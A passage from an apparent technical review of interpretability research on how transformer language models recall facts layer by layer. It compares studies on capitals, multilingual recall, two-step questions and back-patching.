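The two papers place the switch four layers apart in GPT-2 Medium. The solved example probably doesn't explain the gap, because examples make the words appear at earlier layers in GPT-2 Small, but here the switch comes later in the prompt with the example. The choice of country may explain part of it. Poland is not among the 15 countries in the other study, and some of those, such as France and England, probably appear with their capitals in the training text more often than Poland does. The question-and-answer format may also delay the switch.

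The two results also differ in what they measure, since one is the top token on a single prompt and the other is the point where two average probabilities cross. The averages can cross early if the capital leads by a wide margin on a few prompts while the country leads narrowly on the rest. Suppose that on one of four prompts the capital has a probability of 0.9 and the country 0.05, and on the other three the capital has 0.2 and the country 0.4. The averages are 0.375 for the capital and about 0.31 for the country, although the country is ahead on three of the four prompts. Measuring the Poland question and the 225 capital prompts the same way would show how much of the four-layer gap remains.

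### Are larger models clearer?

Merullo and colleagues report that the X-shaped curves look sharper in larger models, and point out that deeper models also provide more readings. For example, if "Poland" leads for a stretch equal to 5 per cent of the depth, starting at a random point, that stretch covers 0.6 of a layer in a 12-layer model. With one reading per layer, no reading would fall within it on 40 per cent of prompts. In a 24-layer model the stretch covers 1.2 layers, so at least one reading always falls within it. The argument's average curve would therefore be higher in the deeper model even if both models did the same thing.

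Researchers could remove this advantage by reading BLOOM at only 12 of its 70 layers and comparing the result with GPT-2 Small. If the X still looked sharper in BLOOM, the number of readings would not explain the difference.

GPT-J also helps to separate the effects of size and depth. It has four times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL (6 billion against 1.5 billion) but fewer layers (28 against 48). The pattern should be clearer in GPT-J if size makes it clearer, and in GPT-2 XL if the number of readings does.

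GPT-J might show a clearer argument stage than GPT-2 simply because its layers are parallel. A single GPT-2 layer can bring in "Poland" and replace it before the next reading, which a parallel layer can't do.

Filtering for correct answers also changes which prompts are averaged for each model size. A large model answers more prompts correctly, so its average includes rare countries that are missing from a small model's average. A fair comparison would use only prompts that every model answers correctly.

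Llama-2-7B gives no support to a simple trend. It is about 60 times the size of GPT-2 Small, yet its stages overlap more.

### Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma

Studies of more recent open models have examined related questions but have not repeated the original measurement. Khandelwal and Pavlick come closest, testing Llama 3 models on two-step questions that require finding, for example, a landmark's country and then that country's capital. In the 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over the prompts it answers correctly, the input word peaks first, then the intermediate word, then the answer.

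The early peak is weak evidence for argument formation. The curves combine several positions, and a word is often easy to decode at its own position in the first layers, so the input word could peak first without ever reaching the last position. The prompts also differ considerably from "What is the capital of Poland?" because they contain ten solved examples and usually give the input word without stating the relation.

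*From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen which continent a country is in and found a more surprising result. This relation is far from one-to-one, since many countries share each continent, so by the one-to-one rule the country should not surface first. The study tested whether the last position carries information about which country the question concerns, apart from information about its continent. It did not decode the country's name.

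In Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, the test worked as follows.

1. Record the vector at the last position for six countries, two each from Africa, Asia and Europe, and find the two directions that best separate the continents.
2. Take a pair of countries from different continents, such as Kenya and China, and subtract one country's vector from the other's.
3. Remove the continent directions from this difference, along with a direction that selects between items listed in a prompt. Rescale what remains to length 1 and call it $r$.
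4. Ask about Kenya in different words, and move the vector at the last position along $r$ to China's side.
5. Compare the effect on the answer, and on the continent directions in later layers, with the effect of random changes of the same length.

If $h$ is the vector for Kenya and $b$ is the midpoint between the vectors for Kenya and China, the change in step 4 is

$$h' = h - 2\,\big(r \cdot (h - b)\big)\, r$$

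This reverses the part of the vector that distinguishes Kenya from China along $r$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $r$ alone.

In Qwen, the country direction first grew stronger. Reversing it then began to change the answer and the later continent information, while the continent information was still forming. So country information at the last position helps determine what the later layers retrieve. This is close to argument formation and function application, on a relation where one would expect neither from GPT-2 Medium's results.

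How close depends on what $r$ contains. As Wei and colleagues acknowledge, two directions fitted to six countries can't capture everything the model represents about continents. Some of the remaining difference between Kenya and China may be about Africa and Asia, and reversing it would then change part of the answer directly. A pair from the same continent, such as Kenya and Nigeria, would be a useful control, because reversing their difference should leave the continent unchanged but could alter the answer to a later question about the capital.

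The order also varies between models. In a version of the task that mentions two countries and asks about one, the two kinds of information partly overlap in the middle layers of Gemma. In Llama, changing the direction that indicates which country is being asked about has no sustained effect in any range of layers. This version is harder to compare with the Poland prompt because the model has to choose between two countries as well as recall a continent.

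If GPT-2 Medium resembles Qwen, the argument that seems to be missing in the country-to-language task may still be present. The last position could contain enough information about Mexico to retrieve "Spanish" without "Mexico" ranking highly among 50,000 tokens. Repeating the Qwen experiment on GPT-2 Medium, with languages instead of continents, could test this.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examine the subject's position in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, for example, they freeze the vectors at her name from a given layer onwards and check whether the model still answers "German". For most facts, the model still answers correctly when the freeze starts in the early or middle layers.

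They conclude that the answer is fully available at the subject's position by then, in which case attention heads could carry "German" straight to the last position. But freezing the name's vector still lets the last position run through its remaining layers. The frozen vector might completely represent Angela Merkel without yet encoding her language, which feedforward layers at the last position could still supply. The test therefore shows when the subject's position holds enough information for the model to answer, but it doesn't show where the model computes the answer.

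They also found that processing a subject usually requires several non-adjacent layers, and that for most facts a second set of layers can do the same job. If processing at the last position is similarly flexible, the layer at which the answer takes over could vary between prompts within one model, and averaging across prompts would blur these differences into a gradual rise.

### A model without attention heads

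Mamba-2 is a state space model. Each layer updates a fixed-size summary as each token arrives, instead of using attention heads to access every earlier token. Information about "France" can reach the last position only through these summaries, so testing Mamba-2 can help show whether the stages depend on attention.

Shinde (2026), in *Density Field State Space Models*, decoded the layers of a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters and 48 layers. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the rank of "Paris" improves rapidly between layers 15 and 31, then stays between second and fifth through the final layer. Capitals in general level off at third to fifth. This rapid rise resembles function application, but there is no saturation because the answer never ranks first.

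These ranks, from third to fifth, come from a heavily compressed version of the model, in which most weights take up a single bit. Compression raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among, from 14.3 to 49.2. Shinde reports that the original model doesn't put city names first either, and attributes this to the model's size, but doesn't give the original's ranks.

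Size may not be the only reason the compressed model ranks "Paris" third. The prompt could also be continued as "The capital of France is located", and "located" is among the words that decode from the model's later layers, as it is in GPT-2 Small with "X's capital is". "Paris" could therefore rank third because the prompt allows other continuations. Adding a solved example to the prompt would test whether the model can rank the capital first when the format calls for it.

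Shinde also swapped the vector at the last position between prompts about two countries. For all 45 pairs of 10 countries, the swap made the other country's capital more likely than the original country's from some layer onward. Shinde places these layers between 32 and 36, or 69 to 77 per cent of the depth, close to where the answer takes over in several transformers.

The exact window is doubtful and may be somewhat wider than the five layers from 32 to 36. The paper reports a mean of 34 and a standard deviation of 2.0, but values between 32 and 36 can vary that much only if about half of them lie at each end. The paper also says that no pair flips before layer 28, which would be an odd remark if none flipped before layer 32.

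Like Agarwal's swaps, these can't show whether the last position holds "Germany" or "Berlin". The decoded ranks could, but Shinde tracked only the answer's rank. Mamba-2 might move the country to the last position and then convert it to the capital, as GPT-2 does, or it might move the capital there directly. Plotting the ranks of both "France" and "Paris" in the uncompressed model, with a solved example in the prompt, would show which it does.

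## Recall in which the argument does not surface first

When GPT-2 Medium names a country's language or a person's nationality, the answer on average reaches first place without the argument rising ahead of it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known account of how a model could do this. It calls the argument the subject and the answer the attribute, and describes three steps.

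1. Early feedforward layers attach many facts to the subject at its own last token. This is subject enrichment.
2. Attention heads carry information about the relation to the last position.
3. Later attention heads read the enriched subject and write the requested fact at the last position. This is attribute extraction.

Nothing in these steps requires the word "Poland" to reach the last position.

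### Attention heads that deliver the answer

The evidence comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which Merullo and colleagues also tested. Geva and colleagues gave each model about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". To find out when information reaches the last position, they stopped that position from attending to certain words over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject in the middle to upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, and the effect was largest in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

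To measure enrichment, they decoded the top 50 tokens at the subject's last position and calculated the share that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share grew through the layers to almost half. For "Iron Man", the decoded tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Setting ten consecutive early feedforward layers to zero at that position lowered the share by about 88 per cent in GPT-2 XL, whereas doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30 per cent.

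To study extraction, they decoded each sublayer's output at the last position separately and checked whether the top token was the model's answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one attention sublayer on 68.2 per cent of prompts, and in at least one feedforward layer on 31.3 per cent. When an attention sublayer produced the answer, the same word ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's position. The heads must therefore do more than copy the top-ranked word at that position.

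If this account is right, early decoding at the last position should at first show at most some sign of the relation. The answer should then jump after an attention sublayer, and the argument doesn't have to rank first at any point. In the Poland trace, by contrast, "Poland" ranks first for four layers, and "Warsaw" overtakes it after a feedforward sublayer.

The two accounts differ less than the extraction rates suggest. In layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, the feedforward layer is mostly responsible for putting the capital ahead, although its output alone decodes to neither the country nor the capital. The method of Geva and colleagues would record no extraction there, so the 31.3 per cent extraction rate is better read as a minimum for the feedforward layers' contribution.

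The same study also tracked only the answer at the last position, so it does not show whether the subject ever surfaced there. Many subjects would be hard to track anyway. "Beats Music", for example, spans several tokens, so no single entry in the decoded ranking represents it.

### Partial evidence that adds up

*Summing Up the Facts* accepts that the subject's representation is enriched but disputes that the attention heads pick out only the requested fact. It examines 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8B, and sorts the heads at the last position by which words they draw on.

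| Component | What it promotes | Share of the answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the subject, requested or not | 18% |
| Relation heads | Many possible answers to the relation, whatever the subject | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both | 27% |
| Feedforward layers | Many possible answers to the relation | 30% |

The shares leave out several components that lower the answer's score, and the boundaries between the types of head are somewhat arbitrary.

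Subject heads often promote facts about the subject that are irrelevant to the prompt. One promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads promote words that fit the relation but not necessarily the subject. On the prompt "England has the capital city of", the strongest one favours "city" and ranks "London" seventh, "Paris" 25th and "Delhi" 31st. "London" becomes the top answer because both the subject and the relation raise its score.

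The feedforward layers promote many capitals, whatever the subject, and don't favour the right one. This closely resembles the shared push from countries to capitals that could explain the Poland update. On the ten prompts about capitals, removing these layers' direct contribution to the output raised the average loss by 223 per cent, compared with 206 per cent for relation heads, 91 for mixed heads and 67 for subject heads. The two accounts differ over what makes the right capital stand out. In the three-stage account it is the country already in the stream, and in the additive account it is separate evidence for the capital from the subject and mixed heads.

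An additive model could still produce a trace that looks like argument formation. Suppose two sets of components add the following invented amounts to the logits of four words.

| Source | "Poland" | "Warsaw" | "Rome" | "city" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the country | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads and feedforward layers that respond to "capital of" | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

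Early decoding shows "Poland" and then "Warsaw" if the first row comes first, or "city" and then "Warsaw" if the second does. The final logits are the same in both cases. "Warsaw" would still finish with 6 points if the heads had never written the 4 points for "Poland". In this example the argument's early lead is a by-product, whereas in the three-stage account later layers need the argument to find the answer.

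### Relation words before answers

In Llama-3.2-3B, a relation word often surfaces first. *Paths Not Taken*, a 2025 study by a group that includes Eickhoff and Pavlick from the original three-stage paper, decodes the last position of this 28-layer model on 477 facts. The facts cover ten relations, such as a country's religion or an object's colour. Each fact appears in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, for a total of 2,862 prompts.

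For the prompt "The official religion in Thailand is", the expected sequence is "religion" and then "Buddhism". At layer 16, the relation word or a close synonym ranked first on 43.30 per cent of the English prompts. Correct answers became more common from layer 15 and peaked at layer 21.

At layer 16, more than half of the English prompts had something other than a relation word in first place. The rates cover relation words and answers but not arguments, so an argument such as "Thailand" may rank first on some of those prompts. The choice of relations also matters, because capitals are not among the ten and most of the ten give many arguments the same answer, as religion, language and colour do. GPT-2 Medium showed no argument stage on relations of that kind either. Currencies are closer to one-to-one, so decoding them separately would show whether the country surfaces for that relation.

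"Religion" is a word from the prompt, so the model can copy it to the last position, as it can with "Poland". Its appearance there doesn't prove that later layers use it.

### Answers that pass through English

For prompts in the other five languages, relation words ranked first at layer 16 in 32.65 per cent of cases. When the model answered correctly, the English answer began to climb around layer 10 and ranked first at layer 21 on average. The answer in the prompt's language overtook it only in the last few layers. For a Japanese question about religion in Thailand, "Buddhism" would rank first, then the Japanese word for it.

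This last step resembles function application, with the English answer as the argument. Late feedforward layers seem to do most of the conversion. When the researchers corrupted the input and then restored single components in layers 22 to 25, restoring a feedforward layer recovered 9.8 per cent of the lost probability on average, compared with 2.7 per cent for attention. When a prompt explicitly asks for the translation of an English word, that word also reaches the last position by about layer 17, before the translation replaces it. On this task, in which most words have one main counterpart, a newer model does show something close to the three stages.

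The English answer doesn't always come first. Llama answered 508 of the 2,385 non-English prompts correctly, but on 123 of these the correct English answer did not rank first at layer 21. It may have ranked first at a neighbouring layer, or the model may have reached its answer another way.

The 1,877 wrong answers fall into two groups. In 407 of them (21.7 per cent), the right English answer ranked first at layer 21, but the model didn't translate it correctly into the target language. In the other 1,470, the right English answer did not rank first at that layer, so recall had probably failed. The researchers built a steering vector for each type of failure.

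The translation vector is the average residual stream at the last position on explicit translation prompts minus the average on recall prompts. Adding it at layer 21 tests whether the model lacks the ability to translate or merely fails to use it. Among prompts with the right English answer in the intermediate layers, adding the vector raised the share that ended in the right target-language word from 39.6 to 67.7 per cent, averaged over the five languages, and from zero to 67 per cent in Chinese. The model could evidently translate many of these words but didn't on ordinary recall prompts.

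The recall vector is the average stream on prompts with five solved examples. The researchers doubled it and added it at layer 3. The right English answer then appeared in the intermediate layers on 52 per cent of non-English test prompts, up from 29 per cent, and relation words also appeared more often. Final accuracy on these prompts rose from 20 per cent to 31 with the translation vector, 39 with the recall vector and 41 with both.

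The recall vector averages over all ten relations, so it can't select religion in particular. More likely, it strengthens the model's response to whatever relation the prompt names. Relation words and correct answers both became more common, but the vector could have caused each increase separately. Removing the direction for "religion" at layer 16 and checking whether "Buddhism" still appears would test whether the answer depends on the relation word.

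In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) worked out when the last position receives the relation and the output language. They took the vector at the last position of an English prompt and inserted it into a prompt in another language. They covered English and ten other languages, though some models knew too few facts in some languages to be tested in them.

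Suppose the English prompt asks for the capital of France and the Spanish one for the official language of France. In the middle layers, the insertion makes the model answer "París", with the Spanish accent, so the inserted vector has changed the relation but not the language. If the Spanish prompt instead asks for the capital of Germany, then at somewhat later layers the model answers "Berlin" rather than the Spanish "Berlín". The vector now carries English as the output language but still no country. At even later layers, it carries the answer itself, "Paris".

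This order of relation, language and answer also appeared in XGLM and EuroLLM, two multilingual decoder-only models like GPT-2. In mT5, an encoder-decoder model, the relation and the language arrived at about the same layers. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the decoder does not need to collect them separately because the encoder's final representation of the prompt is available to it at every layer.

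This could be compatible with the detour through English, even though the output language is in place before the answer. Llama's late layers also need the output language to translate "Buddhism" into Japanese or Korean, so the language could already be present while the English word ranks first. The insertions can't show whether an English word ranks first after the language is in place and before the answer is. The models may also differ, since EuroLLM's developers trained it on 35 languages, aiming to cover Europe.

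In both single-stack models, feedforward layers also produced the answer at the last position. For most languages, they often did so when no earlier attention sublayer had. Attention dominated on English prompts. The division of labour that Geva and colleagues found in two English models is therefore not general.

### Chicago before Springfield

A wrong answer can also lead before the correct one does. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) compares the layers of language models with the way people resolve competing answers. One test asks for the capitals of 22 countries and 40 US states. In 42 of these 62 cases, the largest city is not the capital, as in Illinois, where Chicago competes with Springfield. In the other 20, the wrong answer is a weaker competitor, such as Marseille for France.

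They decoded every layer of 18 language models with between 124 million and 405 billion parameters. Let $\Delta^{l}$ be the log probability of the right city minus that of the wrong city at layer $l$, let $m$ be its lowest value in any layer, and let $L$ be the last layer. Their "change of mind" score is zero if $m$ is never negative, and otherwise

$$\text{CoM} = \min(0, \Delta^{L}) - m$$

Suppose the wrong city's largest lead is 2. The score is 2 if the right city finishes ahead, and 1.5 if the wrong city still leads by 0.5 at the end.

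When the wrong answer was a large city, the scores were higher and the right city took a lasting lead in later layers. OLMo-2 with 13 billion parameters favoured wrong answers like Chicago in its intermediate layers and right answers like Springfield later. The smallest GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters favoured the right one throughout. Medium-sized models generally switched between the wrong and right city the most.

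The additive account explains this pattern easily. "Chicago" is associated with Illinois and is a city, so subject and relation heads both promote it, and only evidence specific to capitals can separate it from "Springfield". The function vector for capitals similarly promoted Johannesburg and Durban as well as Pretoria. But Hu and colleagues compared only two cities per question, so "Illinois" could have been the top prediction before either city was.

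Word frequency may also explain part of the result. Chicago is mentioned far more often than Springfield, and Paris more often than Marseille. Early decoding tends to favour common words in the lower layers, which would help the wrong city in the first case and the right one in the second, even if the model had recalled nothing yet. The tuned lens gave similar results, but it can also favour common words when a layer holds little information. A better control would compare "Chicago" with "Springfield" on questions about Ohio and subtract that difference from the original result.

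### Relations, subjects or parallel routes

These accounts need not conflict over whether the relation or the argument arrives first. In Agarwal's swaps, the relation took control at the last position earlier than the argument did. The swaps covered eight types of prompt, including capitals, past tenses and plurals. On a prompt about capitals, the relation could therefore arrive first without producing a readable word, followed by "Poland" and then "Warsaw".

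The route could depend on the relation. Heads might deliver a language or a nationality directly, while feedforward layers turn "abolish" into "abolished" at the last position. The route could also depend on the subject, if the conjecture is right that heads copy the bare argument when early layers have not attached the needed fact. In that case, within the same relation, the names of obscure countries should surface more often than those of famous ones. Finally, the route could depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early feedforward layers play a key role in storing facts in GPT-type models, while facts in Qwen models are concentrated more in attention.

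The best evidence for parallel routes within one prompt comes from facts that change over time. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where changing the year to 2020 changes the answer from Real Madrid to Juventus. It tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and controlled which positions could attend to the year.

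The year affects the answer by two routes. It changes the vector at Ronaldo's name, which attention heads at the last position then read, much as in the enrichment account. Heads also carry the year directly to the last position. Each route alone helped the right answer, and their separate gains summed to within 5 per cent of the gain from both together in three models and within 7 per cent in the fourth. Both routes helped in 73 to 82 per cent of the prompts where at least one did. The route through the name supplied 64 to 75 per cent of the gain for offices that people held, but 20 to 46 per cent for sports teams.

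To see what happens on the direct route, Niwa and colleagues ran the prompt with one year and added the difference in what the heads would have brought from the other year. Let $D$ be the logit of the other year's answer minus that of the original answer. They measured how far the change moved the model towards its behaviour on the other prompt:

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{original}}}{D_{\text{other}} - D_{\text{original}}}$$

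$R$ was between roughly 0.37 and 0.5 when the feedforward layers' outputs at the last position were allowed to change, but at most 0.01 when the researchers held them at their original values. The heads had moved the year to that position, and the feedforward layers had turned it into a preference for one team.

This is good causal evidence that a model released long after GPT-2 can do something like function application. A shared push can't explain the result, because it would be the same for both years and would remain under the restriction. However, the year only selects among the facts about Ronaldo, and the study doesn't show whether "2020" became readable at the last position.

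### A test on the same prompts

A similar experiment could distinguish between the accounts of how transformers recall capitals. It would use pairs of prompts that differ only in the country, such as Poland and Japan.

1. Run both prompts and record the ranks of the country, the relation word and the capital at the last position after each sublayer.
2. Run the Japan prompt again, adding the difference in what the heads bring from earlier positions on the Poland prompt. Hold the feedforward outputs at the last position at their Japan values, and measure how far "Warsaw" gains on "Tokyo".
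3. Run the Poland prompt again with the attention outputs unchanged. From the layer where information about the country arrives, replace the feedforward outputs at the last position with their averages over ordinary text, and compare "Warsaw" with "Poland".

| What happens on the prompt | Gain of "Warsaw" on "Tokyo" in step 2 | Higher score in step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads deliver the capital | Remains | "Warsaw" |
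| Heads deliver the country, and feedforward layers look up its capital | Mostly disappears | "Poland" |
| Heads deliver the country, and feedforward layers push from countries to capitals in general | Mostly remains | "Poland" |
| Heads deliver both | Partly remains | Either |

Step 3 is needed because, under the word2vec geometry, both a general push and heads that deliver the capital would pass step 2.

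The heads' contribution should include every earlier position, not only the country's. *Summing Up the Facts* describes a head in Pythia-6.9B that attends only to the relation words but still promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. The head stopped doing this when the researchers prevented the relation words from attending to the name, so facts about a subject can reach the last position through the words in between.

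Running all three steps on capitals, languages and currencies for the same countries would show whether the route depends on the relation, the country or both. The ranks from step 1 would show whether an early lead for "Poland" predicts the route. If "Poland" also leads on prompts where the heads output the capital, early decoding alone can't identify function application.

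## Questions that need two facts in sequence

Some questions chain two relations. To name the capital of the country that contains the ruined palace Taq-i Kisra, a model needs two facts, that the palace is in Iraq and that Iraq's capital is Baghdad. Here $x$ is the palace, $f(x)$ is Iraq and $g(f(x))$ is Baghdad. If a model surfaces an argument and then applies a function to it, early decoding should show the palace, then "Iraq", then "Baghdad". "Iraq" would be both the output of the first function and the argument of the second.

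Unlike "Poland" in the one-step question, "Iraq" isn't in the prompt, so if it surfaces, the model has recalled it.

### Eighteen two-step tasks

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested this prediction on 18 tasks. Nine of them chain two facts, such as a film's director and the director's birth year. Three require the antonym of an English word in Spanish, German or French. The other six involve numbers, colours or spelling, for example adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

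The model has to infer both relations from ten solved examples, which show only inputs and final answers.

Models often fail to combine two facts even when they can recall each one separately. Depending on the task, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed on 20 to 100 per cent of the questions whose separate steps it could answer. On four of the tasks, this "compositionality gap" averaged 72 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 39 per cent for the 405-billion-parameter version, which did no better than the 70-billion-parameter version. The main results cover 12 tasks and leave out six others, in which the 3-billion-parameter model answered every step correctly for fewer than ten questions.

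### Sequential and direct recall

Khandelwal and Pavlick score each question by the highest reciprocal rank that the intermediate result reaches in any layer, at any position from the input to the end of the prompt. When the two steps can be done in either order, such as finding a word's antonym and translating it, the intermediate result from either order counts.

When the model answered correctly, the score was high for almost every antonym-then-Spanish question and low for almost every question about a director's birth year. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that the model has two mechanisms. The sequential mechanism computes $f(x)$ and then $g(f(x))$, while the direct one computes $g(f(x))$ from $x$ without a detectable intermediate result.

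They also report that 82 per cent of all questions score either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Reciprocal rank can easily produce such a split without two separate groups, because only ranks three to ten fall between those limits. If the best ranks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, about 88 per cent would fall outside that range. The contrast between tasks is better evidence for two mechanisms.

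The antonym tasks may also be a special case. Llama-3.2-3B often passes through English even on one-step questions, so the English antonym may appear because the answer is in Spanish, not because the question has two steps.

A low score is harder to interpret. For Martin Scorsese, the score depends on the token "Martin", but a vector could identify the director well enough for later layers to find his birth year without ranking "Martin" above other first names. The answer has a similar problem, because Llama 3 splits "1942" into "194" and "2". The readings cover the prediction of "194", which requires only the decade, and a film's own date already gives a hint about the decade.

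Accuracy was only weakly related to the score across tasks, with an $r^2$ of 0.22. With only 12 tasks, there could be no relationship or a fairly strong one. The intermediate word also appears on many questions that the model gets wrong, so recalling $f(x)$ is evidently not enough for a right answer. Averaged over all tasks, the word's signal looked weaker for wrong answers than for right ones, but Khandelwal and Pavlick attribute most of this difference to the mix of tasks in each group.

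### When one offset fits the whole task

To explain why some tasks look direct, Khandelwal and Pavlick return to the geometry of word2vec. They ask whether a single offset leads from the inputs to the final answers, skipping the intermediate step. Let $e_i$ be the average input embedding of the tokens in the $i$-th input, and $v_i$ the unembedding direction of the first token of its answer. The offset with the smallest squared error over $n$ questions is the average difference:

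$$b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (v_i - e_i)$$

They fit $b$ on 100 questions and score it on the rest by the cosine between $e_j + b$ and $v_j$, the direction of the real answer. The example below uses invented two-dimensional vectors and two questions per fit.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions used for the fit | (1, 0) → (4, 3) and (0, 1) → (3, 5) | (1, 0) → (4, 0) and (0, 1) → (−1, 5) |
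| Offset | (3, 3.5) | (1, 2) |
| New input | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Predicted answer | (4, 4.5) | (2, 3) |
| Real answer | (4, 4) | (3, −1) |
| Cosine | 1.00 | 0.26 |

Across the 12 tasks, a better fit correlated with a weaker trace of the intermediate result, with an $r^2$ of 0.65 and an average $r^2$ of 0.66 over five models. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that training turns some two-step functions into basic units that a model can apply in one step, and that the model falls back on separate steps for the others.

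The correlation is strong, but it comes from only 12 tasks. Even if they were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for $r^2$ would run from about 0.2 to 0.9, and they aren't independent, since three of them begin with the same antonym step. Repeating the analysis on other models doesn't help, because the tasks stay the same. The correlation also compares whole tasks, so it doesn't show that, within one task, the questions that fit the offset best are the ones the model answers directly.

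A task can score high because its answers are alike, even if the offset doesn't connect inputs to answers. In Task A, the two answers used for the fit point in nearly the same direction. Their average, (3.5, 4), has a cosine of 1.00 with the new answer, so a prediction that ignored the input would have done just as well. Birth years could behave the same way, since most begin with one of a few similar tokens such as "193" and "194", and the fit may then measure how alike the answers are.

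An offset from the intermediate word to the final answer also predicted which tasks looked sequential ($r^2 = 0.51$), while an offset from the input to the intermediate word did not ($r^2 = 0.02$). The two successful fits have only the final answers in common. Subtracting the average answer's score from the offset's score would show how much the input contributes.

Even with that correction, the correlation couldn't show that the geometry determines which mechanism the model uses. An input and final answer that often occur together in the training text might produce both a good fit and direct recall. Training small models on the same facts while varying how often the two occur together would better separate cause from effect.

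### Moving the intermediate result

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether the intermediate result affects the answer by moving vectors between tasks with the same first step. Suppose one prompt asks for the antonym of "big" in German and another for the antonym of "hot" in Spanish. They took the vector from the point in the German run where the intermediate word was most readable and inserted it into the Spanish run at layer 18 of 28. The table shows how much the scores of four possible answers changed on average across antonym tasks, using these two words as an illustration.

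| Answer | Meaning and language | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "frío" | Antonym of "hot", Spanish | −0.95 |
| "kalt" | Antonym of "hot", German | −0.40 |
| "pequeño" | Antonym of "big", Spanish | +0.20 |
| "klein" | Antonym of "big", German | +0.24 |

The rise of "pequeño" matters most because it is not the answer to either prompt. It combines the antonym from one prompt with the language from the other, as expected if later layers translate whatever antonym they receive. But the inserted vector suppresses the original answer much more than it promotes "pequeño". It also promotes "klein" about as much as "pequeño", so the vector carries more than the antonym.

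Translation is also a difficult case for this test, since "small", "pequeño" and "klein" share a meaning. A vector that already held the German answer in a language-neutral form could promote the Spanish word too. Tasks that go from a product to its company, and then to the company's chief executive or headquarters, give a cleaner test because a company doesn't share a meaning with either. The effects were smaller on these tasks, but still larger when the company had been readable than when it had not.

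### Looking up the second fact too late

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) instead stated both relations in the prompt, as in "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested whether the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" made the model recall Stevie Wonder, and whether stronger recall of him helped it use its stored information about his mother. For some types of relation, more than 80 per cent of prompts showed both effects. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first step, and only that step improved clearly with model size.

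*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) traces where each step happens in six Llama and Pythia models. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the intermediate result is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer with either the song's title or the word "performer" left out, since it might have answered those by guessing or by simple association.

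With a patchscope, they could read the intermediate result at the end of the song's title in 46 to 75 per cent of correctly answered questions. In the 40-layer Llama 2, it first appeared there at layer 8 on average, and the answer appeared at the last position around layer 17. In all six models, feedforward layers' outputs at the last position decoded to the predicted word more often than attention sublayers' outputs did. Both findings fit a model that looks up Lennon early, passes the result on and applies "spouse of" later, although the first lookup happens at the title, not the last position.

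This order could explain why models fail on some questions even when they can recall each fact separately. If the model recalls Lennon only after the layers that store facts about spouses, it can't use those layers to find his spouse. The evidence on timing is mixed. In four of the six models, the intermediate result appeared later on failed questions than on successful ones, by three layers in the 32-layer Llama 3. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier on failed questions.

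Biran and colleagues tested the explanation with back-patching, which gives a late vector a second pass through earlier layers.

1. Run the model on a question it gets wrong, and save the vector at one position after a late layer.
2. Run the same question again, and replace the vector at that position in an earlier layer with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers process it, and check the answer.

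At least one pair of layers produced the right answer for 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions, depending on the model and position. The models' existing weights therefore contained what was needed to answer many of these questions.

These percentages come from choosing the best pair of layers for each question after seeing the result. A 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. If each pair had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of producing the right answer by accident, about 39 per cent of questions would have at least one success. Attempts on the same question are not independent, and a random disturbance is unlikely to produce "Yoko Ono" unless that answer was already a strong candidate. Still, a control that inserts equally disruptive vectors from other questions would show how much of the gain comes from the second pass. Biran and colleagues acknowledge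 that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

A small model trained from scratch gives clearer support for the idea that the later layers lack the second fact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on some of the two-step questions that combine them. It learned to answer new two-step questions, but only if it had already seen their second fact used as a second step in training, not just on its own.

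Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of training requires. For a single fact, the lower layers can find the answer, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. In a two-step question, the lower layers look up the first fact, so the upper layers have to look up the second, which they never learned to do for that fact. Further training only the upper layers, on single facts given as internal vectors, substantially improved accuracy on the failing questions. A looped design also solved the problem by passing the vectors through the same four layers twice, which in effect builds back-patching into the model.

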